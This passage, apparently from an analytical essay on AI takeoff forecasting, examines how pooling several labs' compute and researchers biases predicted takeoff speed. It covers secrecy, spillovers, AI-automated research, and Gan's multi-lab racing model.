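| Leader's own, with its share rising until the end of 2027 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Leader's own, with its share rising throughout | 2.0 years | 5.9 years | 4.0 years |

The world's stock starts 20 times higher than the leader's, so the pooled forecast puts the start of takeoff more than a year too early. But the world's stock grows more slowly, so if the leader's share keeps rising, most of that error is gone by the end of takeoff. By then the leader would have more than half of the world's AI compute, which is hard to imagine while it has strong rivals. The scenario in the middle row is more plausible, and there pooling barely changes the length of takeoff.

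Greater secrecy would shift the error in the opposite direction. If labs stopped publishing and kept their best models to themselves, each would rely more on its own experiments, and a model fitted to a more open period would overstate progress. A single-company model would make the same 34% error as the pooled model in the table, because its fitted constant also includes help from other labs that the company would no longer get.

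Secrecy might not work. A Lawfare article argues that rivals rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer one another's AI work, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Open-weight models have been catching up faster, which fits that view. But this evidence is mainly about what followers learn from the leader. The leader gains little by copying a weaker model, so its benefit from rivals' work could shrink even while they keep up.

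### When AI does the research

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) sets the labour of AIs doing research equal to compute multiplied by software efficiency, which gives compute the full exponent λ. With Davidson and Houlden's values, the exponent on compute is 0.6 when AIs do the research, up from 0.3 when people do it and compute only runs experiments.

A model that pools several labs' chips can match past progress and still overestimate progress once AI does all the research. Suppose a forecaster counts the five labs' chips but only OpenAI's staff, and sets the constant to match OpenAI's past progress. Once AI does all the research, the pooled chips count as labour too, so the model predicts progress about 1.5 times too fast (3.5^0.3). If the pool includes the whole world's chips, the prediction is 1.9 times too fast.

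Pooling the world's researchers as well as its chips can make the forecast too slow instead of too fast. If the leader employs a twentieth of the world's AI researchers but uses a ninth of its AI chips, its share of the research rises as chips replace people. A model with a single worldwide workforce and a single pool of chips leaves out that gain and predicts progress about 20% too slow.

Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem in their central example by considering one lab, which they suppose can run AI systems equal to a million human researchers. If the lab employs 1,000 people, that is roughly enough to replace each of them with 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast. By their simple formula, this would speed up software progress 15-fold. Using the five labs' chips but only one lab's staff would allow 105 copies of each researcher and give a 22-fold speed-up. In their simulation, doubling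 the initial speed makes the software explosion happen twice as fast, so an explosion that would take one lab a year would appear to take about eight months. That error is modest compared with their own uncertainty about the initial speed-up, which they allow to be anywhere from twofold to 32-fold.

More chips may also speed up self-improvement less than these formulas imply. Ord stresses the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. A developer with 3.5 times the compute can run more experiments in each round, but if training and testing a new model takes three months, it still completes only four rounds a year. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Extra chips could shorten some rounds by speeding up training, but they would not remove steps that have to happen in sequence.

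Rapid self-improvement would also make rivals' findings less useful to the leader. Ord points out that it would widen the gap in ability between the leader and a rival a few months behind. If progress became five times as fast, a six-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader would then learn little from its rivals even if they published everything, so a model fitted to today's spillovers would predict too fast a takeoff.

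### Models with several developers

Most published takeoff models follow either one company or the whole world. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs, each with its own compute and frontier model. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, it lasts 18 months when labs use half their compute for capability research. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of progress at a given level of AI ability rises with the square root of research compute.

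If a lab has m times less research compute than in the baseline, Gan's formula for the length of takeoff becomes

2^(months ÷ 12) = 1 + √m × (2^1.5 − 1).

Gan reports that halving research compute lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, dividing compute by 3.5 gives 25.7 months, and multiplying it by 3.5 gives 11.8. Crediting one of these labs with 3.5 times its actual compute would therefore make an 18-month takeoff look a third shorter. The effect is smaller than a drop to 53% in the pace of research would produce on its own, because compute keeps growing and a slower lab reaches the later stages with more of it. Gan chose the model's constant to produce the 18 months, so the error appears only if the forecaster changes the compute without refitting the constant.

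Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, where every lab publishes its findings immediately and all work from a shared frontier. Gan takes the research input to be the average of the labs' contributions rather than their sum, so sharing doesn't directly speed up research. This assumption keeps the focus on the labs' incentives but leaves out the main benefit of combining research. If the three labs' inputs were added instead, takeoff would last about 12.5 months at the same research share.

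The number of rivals may matter more because it changes labs' incentives to race than because it divides up compute. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up improves its chance of commercial leadership but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe. Two racing labs take 27.7 months, three take 18, and four or five take 14.6. A takeoff model that simply adds up compute assumes that a merged developer would do as much research as its parts did, so it would leave out any slowdown that came from having fewer rivals. Gan's figures are better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size, because they describe an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan chose how strongly labs compete so that three of them would put half their compute into research.

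*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion with the industry's total resources held fixed. When those resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend more on speed and less on safety, so total speed increases. By contrast, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* expects a merger to speed up development initially, because it would combine all western compute. It adds that China might speed up in response, and that a larger American lead could leave more time to slow down later.

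Tests of spillovers are scarcer. The documentation for Epoch AI's GATE model lists an optional add-on for positive externalities in research, which are benefits to people other than those who pay for the research. Running GATE with and without the add-on would be a useful first test, though neither run would represent five particular labs.

Other modelling choices move forecasts by as much as pooling does. In Davidson's sensitivity analysis, the inputs that most affect takeoff speed are the compute needed for full automation, the distance from partial to full automation, and the penalty for parallel research. That penalty also determines how much difference pooled research makes. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model, its median date for AI that can fully take over coding became about five years later in the comparison it analysed most closely. *AI Futures Timelines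 and Takeoff Model* attributes the largest part of that change, about two years, to expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. It attributes about one year to slower expected growth in the leading project's compute and staff, and about another to including compute for experiments.
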